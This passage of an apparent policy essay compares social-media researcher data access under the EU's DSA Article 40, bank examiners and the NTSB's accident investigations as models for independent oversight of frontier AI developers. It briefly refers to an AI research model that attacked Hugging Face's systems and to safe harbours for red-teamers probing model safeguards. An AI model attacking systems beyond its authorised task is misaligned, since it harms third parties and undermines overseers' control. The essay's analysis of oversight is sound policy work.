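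Meta's claim and Wagner's verdict are compatible. The academics were free to report what they found, but Meta had no obligation to invite them again, and it announced no comparable project for the 2024 election.

A later dispute shows that control over the platform matters as well as control over the text. In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the 2020 election to reduce misinformation. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. The researchers' editorial freedom also didn't stop Meta from promoting the results in its own way. Critics writing in *The Politics of Social Media Research*, published by Tech Policy Press, accused the company of using nuanced findings to exonerate itself.

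### Access that companies withdrew

Researchers at New York University created the Ad Observatory to avoid depending on Facebook for data. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanations for showing them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the researchers stop. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts.

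Facebook said it had to protect users' privacy under its settlement with the FTC. An FTC official then wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the settlement didn't prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The volunteers had agreed to share what they saw, so the privacy argument was weak for their data. But Facebook said the extension also collected information about advertisers who had not agreed.

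Twitter ended free access to its data interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Twitter's cheapest package for large organisations reportedly cost $42,000 a month, more than most research groups could pay. Meta's replacement for CrowdTangle was closed to most journalists.

Neither company had to break an agreement to withdraw researchers' access. Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, needed revenue, and Facebook had been repeatedly embarrassed by lists of its most popular posts made with CrowdTangle. Researchers who had spent years building tools around these services had no right to object.

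### What Article 40 requires

Article 40 of the DSA gave researchers a right to request data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, but only for research on systemic risks there, such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*, which reports on a November 2026 meeting in Paris, describes two routes to access.

| | Public data | Non-public data |
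|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts, likes and shares | What individual users saw; results of tests on the algorithm |
| Who may apply | Researchers, including those at nonprofits outside academia | Researchers at a research organisation |
| Who assesses the application | The platform | A national regulator |

The route to non-public data opened in October 2025, when the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, took effect. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions that applicants must meet. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also show that their research concerns systemic risk and that they need the particular data for the period requested, and promise to publish the results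 free of charge.

Researchers can apply to the regulator in their own country, but the regulator where the platform is established makes the decision. For most large platforms, that is the Irish regulator. If it approves the researcher, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" with a deadline.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change to the request, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. It can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that disclosure would create significant security weaknesses or expose confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative, such as different data or a more secure way to view the original. The regulator decides whether to accept the change. A platform that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

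Facebook could leave Social Science One waiting for data without offering an alternative. Article 40 requires a platform that objects to a request to explain why to the regulator, which can reject the objection. But the regulator also monitors compliance and can withdraw access at any time, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

### The record so far

#### Public data

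The Commission has penalised one company for failing to give researchers access to public data. In December 2025, it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for that failure, a deceptive verification badge and an inadequate advertising archive, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X had obstructed researchers who applied for access, and that the decision gave it 90 working days to fix the research data and advertising failures. The decision came two years after the Commission opened its case.

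In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data, which often left the researchers with partial or unreliable information. A preliminary finding carries no penalty, and a company can contest it.

A Berlin court moved faster, ordering X on 17 February 2026 to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International access to its public data for research on Hungary's 12 April election. The access was to last until the end of June, without limits on quantity. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes the case. The researchers had less than two months of access before the vote, but they obtained the order themselves, without having to persuade the Commission to act. Outside evaluators have no comparable right under the AI Act, which the Commission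 enforces.

Approval rates still vary widely between platforms. X rejects about three quarters of applications for public data, whereas TikTok approves about three quarters, according to notes by the media scholar Axel Bruns. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) also reports that Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German institute GESIS, pointed out in a September 2026 lecture that platforms had called researchers too careless to handle sensitive data that the same platforms regularly sell.

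#### Non-public data

The stronger right has produced much less. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had obtained data by then. In mid-September, almost eleven months after the procedure began, Weller said that regulators had not approved any applications.

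In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's rejected application to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team asked for posts that it couldn't get reliably through TikTok's research interface, along with user reports and internal moderation guidelines. It applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received the Irish regulator's refusal on 19 February 2026.

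The Irish regulator assessed the application without TikTok's involvement and found that it failed on five of seven points. Among other things, the team had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods it requested or shown that it could keep the data secure. The applicants worked full time at two Dutch universities, but the regulator did not accept that they were eligible researchers because they had submitted documents in a language it doesn't use.

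Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had prepared the application as if it were for a research grant, when it was a legal claim that a platform might challenge in court. They advise others to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. This advice is sensible, but it favours rich institutions, and a small evaluation nonprofit would struggle to follow it.

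The small number of approvals in the first year shows that a law can replace a company's refusal with a long queue at a regulator. It doesn't prove that Article 40 has failed, since regulators were still writing guidance when the first applications arrived. In Britain, by contrast, the High Court on 30 October 2026 upheld demands that the regulator Ofcom had made in February for data on content moderation, according to The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog*. Ofcom defeated three large companies in about eight months, but the ruling gave independent researchers no access.

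Approved researchers will also have to trust the data that platforms send them. Victor Alamercery, a Commission official, acknowledged this at the Paris meeting and said researchers will need to compare the data with other sources, such as advertising archives and court documents. Platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data, which partly addresses Wagner's worry about not knowing what to ask for, but Weller described the catalogues so far as underdeveloped and superficial.

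### Research without permission

Researchers can also collect evidence without asking the company. The Ad Observatory did this with volunteers, and others copy public pages automatically or create test accounts and record what the algorithm recommends. Because the company doesn't choose the sample, this evidence is a good check on official data, but the company can close accounts or sue. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the group published critical research. A federal judge dismissed the suit the next year, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", but a smaller group might have given up before the ruling.

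Anyone with an account can test a released AI model in much the same way, but trying to make it produce dangerous material usually breaks the terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers make two promises to people who do this in good faith. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits if they followed the rules for reporting flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Universities or other independent bodies would help decide who qualifies, and people could appeal against mistakes. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

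OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to research on model safety after seeing an early draft. Developers have since also paid outsiders to find ways past their safeguards, though often by invitation and on condition of secrecy. OpenAI's 2025 contest on biological risks, for example, required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The EU's Code of Practice contains the broadest promise, which is not to retaliate against evaluators, but it protects only those the developer has accepted.

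A safe harbour also doesn't give evaluators any new information, such as a developer's training data or incident logs. It only protects their use of black-box access. Open-weight models allow more than black-box access, because anyone can download them and examine their activations, though usually not their training data.

### How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

Outsiders have to guess what records social media platforms and AI developers hold. Facebook's faulty dataset and OpenAI's incomplete first set of transcripts show that even a cooperative company can accidentally supply misleading evidence. A duty to publish catalogues of records could carry over well from social media to AI, where it could cover a developer's logs and saved model versions as well as its tests.

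A leak of model weights would give away the model itself, which is a different risk from the serious harm that leaked social media data can do to the people in it. Sending weights to dozens of universities would be reckless, so a similar law for AI would have to bring researchers to the developer's equipment. But testing whether a model can write attack code doesn't require anyone's private messages. Developers can't refuse such access by citing the privacy problem that held up Social Science One, unless evaluators want records of real users' conversations.

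The comparison between social media and AI is weakest for experiments. Article 40 gives researchers data that a platform already holds, including results of its own tests, but doesn't require the platform to run new ones. The 2020 studies needed Meta's consent to change people's feeds. AI evaluators need to run new experiments nearly every day, so a right to existing records wouldn't cover most of their work. The AI Act, however, gives the Commission and the experts it appoints access to the model itself.

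Speed also matters more in AI evaluation than in social media research. Goanta and Iamnitchi waited about 80 working days for a refusal, four times the 20 business days that the Code of Practice suggests for evaluating a model. An answer that slow could still help someone studying a past election, but an evaluator would often receive it after the model's release.

Article 40 will soon cover an AI company directly. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 because it can search the web, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (The National Law Review, *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Ireland's regulator will handle requests from vetted researchers, who could ask OpenAI, for instance, for its internal tests of how often ChatGPT misinforms people about voting. They probably couldn't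 get the logs of the research model that attacked Hugging Face, because that model was never part of the service.

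## Bank examiners and aircraft accident investigators

American banks and airlines have had to open their records to outsiders for decades, and the law protects some of what they disclose. Both industries served as models in the 2026 debate about AI. Dario Amodei cited banking when he proposed embedded evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic repeated the comparison in October but admitted it was imperfect. Critics of OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation wanted something closer to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates aircraft accidents.

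### Examiners inside the bank

Government examiners work full time in the offices of the largest American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises their parent companies and many state banks. In 2012, the New York Times reported that about 70 staff from the OCC and 40 from the New York Fed worked inside JPMorgan Chase.

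By statute, OCC examiners may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. They don't need to suspect wrongdoing or ask a judge first. An examiner reviewing loans can pick the files herself, read the credit committee's minutes and talk to whoever approved a bad loan. If she finds a weakness, her agency can issue a formal finding that requires the bank to fix it.

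A bank that refuses to show examiners its records risks a fine and gives the government legal grounds to take it over. Corruptly obstructing an examination carries up to five years in prison. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that regulators can also stop a line of business, limit growth or force out managers. According to 凤凰网's Chinese account of the interview, *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), she saw a fundamental difference between bank regulators and embedded AI evaluators, who can only investigate and report.

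Banks also pay for their own supervision. The OCC charges fees based mainly on a bank's size, and a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a report. AI evaluators have no such income. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that they need "a viable business model".

Compulsory fees don't remove every conflict of interest, because a bank can sometimes change regulators by changing its charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide did this in March 2007, moving from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision. That office was also funded by fees, and Congress abolished it after the financial crisis. A law that let AI developers choose among several licensed evaluators could create the same problem.

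### Secret ratings and privileged documents

Examiners rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5. The bank may not tell customers or investors its rating, and freedom-of-information law exempts examination reports. In a lawsuit, the agency can also claim a "bank examination privilege", which protects examiners' opinions but not the underlying facts. A judge can override the privilege for good reason.

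The main argument for this secrecy is that disclosure could cause a bank run. Depositors who learned that their bank had a rating of 4 might withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail, even though its managers could have repaired it.

Congress also solved a problem with legally privileged documents. Usually, a company that shows a privileged document to one outsider can no longer keep it from others. Qwest, a telephone company under federal investigation, gave two agencies more than 220,000 privileged pages under confidentiality agreements. Shareholders who were suing Qwest then demanded the same pages, and in 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that Qwest had given up its privilege by sharing them.

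Later that year, Congress passed a different rule for banks. A bank that gives privileged material to its regulator keeps the privilege against everyone else. It can show an examiner its lawyers' report on a failed control without having to give the report to shareholders. Lawyers still dispute whether examiners can demand such documents, but the rule removes a bank's best reason to refuse.

AI developers have no similar protection when they share documents with a nonprofit. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic keeps legally privileged information off limits to METR. This is sensible after Qwest, but it could stop METR from reading a lawyer's review of an incident. Congress could remove the risk of waiving privilege by extending the banking rule to approved AI evaluators.

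### Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve had broad access to information about Silicon Valley Bank and still acted too late. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. The Fed's review, led by vice chair Michael Barr and published that April, found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and had not made the bank fix the problems they did identify quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had started preparing an enforcement action in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed.

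Barr partly blamed earlier policy changes, which had weakened the rules for banks of this size and led staff to gather more evidence before acting. His predecessor, Randal Quarles, rejected this explanation. The Fed was also investigating itself, so its account of the causes deserves more caution than its list of missed deadlines.

Because the findings were secret, outsiders could not ask why 31 problems remained open. But publishing them might only have started the run sooner. It is also unclear how much investors would have used them, because the bank's public accounts already showed about $15 billion in unrealised losses on bonds it planned to keep, nearly as much as its equity.

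Resident examiners can miss problems too. JPMorgan had about 110 of them in 2012, but none in the offices of the investment unit that lost about $6 billion that year. Hill acknowledged that people often accuse supervisors of growing too close to the banks they supervise. Federal law requires senior examiners to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined, but it can't stop them from adopting the bank's point of view.

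### The accident board and its parties

The NTSB has roughly 400 employees and covers every kind of transport. Its investigators can enter an accident site, test parts and inspect records. It can subpoena documents and witnesses and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, but it can't fine a company or ground an aircraft. It makes safety recommendations, which the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), must answer but may decline.

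The Board manages with so few people because it borrows experts from the companies involved, under what is called the party system. After a crash, the lead investigator usually invites the airline, the aircraft and engine makers and the pilots' union to become parties. Their engineers join working groups on subjects such as engines or flight recorders, each under an NTSB chair. The parties must declare that they are not there to prepare for a lawsuit, and they can't send lawyers or insurers. The parties help collect facts and may submit their own conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the Board decides the probable cause.

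A manufacturer knows its aircraft best, but it also has the most to lose from an investigation. One safeguard is that the parties' interests often conflict. After USAir Flight 427 crashed in 1994, killing 132 people, Boeing argued that the pilot had probably held the rudder over, while the pilots' union blamed a rudder malfunction. In 1999, the Board concluded that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder in the opposite direction from the pilot's command. RAND researchers who studied the party system for the Board around that time were still concerned about the role of companies facing large lawsuits, and recommended using more independent experts.

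The Board can also punish a party. In January 2024, a door panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. That June, the Board found that Boeing had given reporters non-public details of the investigation. The Board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information and took away its right to question witnesses at the upcoming hearing, but the Board could still subpoena Boeing.

That investigation also showed the limits of a subpoena. The Board wanted to know who had removed and refitted the panel at Boeing's factory, but Boeing said it could find no record of the work. Two months after the accident, the Board's chair complained to a Senate committee that Boeing still hadn't named the 25 people on the door team. Boeing then supplied the names, but the record never appeared.

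#### What the public and the courts can use

The NTSB publishes the factual evidence along with its report, and the law protects companies mainly in court. Nobody may use any part of the Board's report in a damages suit over the accident. Plaintiffs can use the investigators' factual reports and question the investigators about facts, but they have to prove fault through their own experts.

The Board can publish a company's trade secret if necessary to protect health and safety, after giving the company a chance to comment. Trade secrets had more protection in the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI could remove non-public information.

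### Reports that protect the reporter

In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had made the same mistake there about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning the other airlines.

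The FAA responded with a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports the following year. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it another way. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and a pilot with another violation in the past five years can't use it. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its public database.

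NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, including about 100,000 a year shortly before the pandemic. The reports don't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report and may file mainly when they fear a penalty. NASA doesn't verify most reports, and once it removes the names, investigators can't ask the reporter more questions.

Airlines run similar programmes in which a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews employees' reports. These programmes depend on continued agreement, and the one for American Airlines' pilots lapsed in 2008 because the airline and the union disagreed about its terms.

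Officials can also fail to act on what they learn. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA had left the helicopter route in place even though pilots had filed voluntary reports about encounters with helicopters there. After the collision, the NTSB found 15,214 close approaches in FAA data from October 2021 to December 2024.

### Combining protection with compulsion

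Legal protection can lower a developer's cost of disclosing a finding, and compulsion can raise the cost of withholding it. In the earlier worked example, disclosure cost the developer $200 million, while withholding cost $60 million on average, from a 10% chance of a $600 million fine. If a law halved the cost of disclosure, or better inspection doubled the chance of detection, withholding would still cost less. With both changes, disclosure would cost less, at $100 million compared with an average of $120 million for withholding.

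| | 10% chance of detection | 20% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Disclose: $200m; withhold: $60m | Disclose: $200m; withhold: $120m |
| Protection halves the cost | Disclose: $100m; withhold: $60m | Disclose: $100m; withhold: $120m |

Neither change is enough on its own, but with both of them the developer saves $20 million by disclosing.

Bank secrecy keeps findings from the public, which removes most of the cost of bad publicity. The accident board publishes its findings, so it can reduce only the cost of lawsuits. If lawsuits made up $50 million of the $200 million cost of disclosure and the law eliminated them, disclosure would still cost $150 million. The developer would then disclose only if the chance of detection exceeded 25%. An AI accident board would therefore need stronger inspection powers than a regulator that kept everything secret.

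### How well the two models fit AI

A bank needs a charter to operate, but no American developer needs a licence to train or release a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would create a public registry of large developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, but a registry is not a licensing requirement. Anthropic has been pitching its own bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under that bill, registered evaluators would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that in late November Amodei published an outline for legislation that included embedded evaluators and government power to block unsafe models.

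An accident board would be easier to create because it needs subpoena power, not a licensing system. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who proposed one for AI, want clear triggers for an investigation and priority for a single agency, according to Common Dreams. The trigger is hard to define because a board that investigated only deaths or injuries would have ignored the Hugging Face attack, and investigating every unauthorised action would soon require more staff than the board had.

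#### Too few people and too little time

METR has six people inside Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs contrasted them with the teams of examiners at large banks and said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell sells security services, but his point about workload is fair. Six people can examine a few risks closely but can't monitor everything a developer does.

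The party system could help with the shortage. In the Hugging Face case, a board could have made both OpenAI and Hugging Face parties, so that engineers at Hugging Face, the company under attack, could check OpenAI's account against their own server logs. This would work less well when a model misbehaves only inside its developer's own systems, because no other company would have records to check against.

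NTSB investigations usually take a year or two. This is tolerable because airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months. Findings about a company's monitoring or management would stay useful for longer than findings about a single model. AI investigators have an advantage over crash investigators because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model and its test environment for them to run again, but the law would have to require developers to preserve both.

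#### Whom a reporting scheme should protect

Several groups want an AI version of aviation's reporting schemes. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub, probably at NIST. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports, which would rely less on people choosing to come forward. But the people who run the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, have found companies unwilling to contribute after eight years, and they link this to fear of lawsuits. A reporting hub would probably meet the same reluctance unless the law limited how plaintiffs could use the reports.

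Individual AI employees need different protection than pilots do. A pilot reports to NASA partly to avoid losing a licence. Immunity from government penalties would do little to protect an AI engineer, who has no licence and is more likely to fear dismissal. A useful scheme would have to hide the reporter's identity from the developer and forbid retaliation.

#### How much the public should see

Bank-style secrecy fits AI poorly because losing customers can make a bank collapse but doesn't make an AI developer's models more dangerous. Anthropic has also promised more openness than a bank examiner could offer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to be "publicly accountable" but can't publish information that would help malicious actors or that is commercially sensitive. Neither reason justifies hiding an evaluator's conclusion that the safeguards are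 weak.

Hill suspected that AI companies mainly want someone to inspect their work and tell the public that all is well. The accident board's rules are a better model for public reporting because they require the board to publish bad conclusions as well as good ones. Under such rules, if a developer's agents damaged another company's systems, that company could still sue using the facts the board had published, but it would need its own experts to prove negligence.
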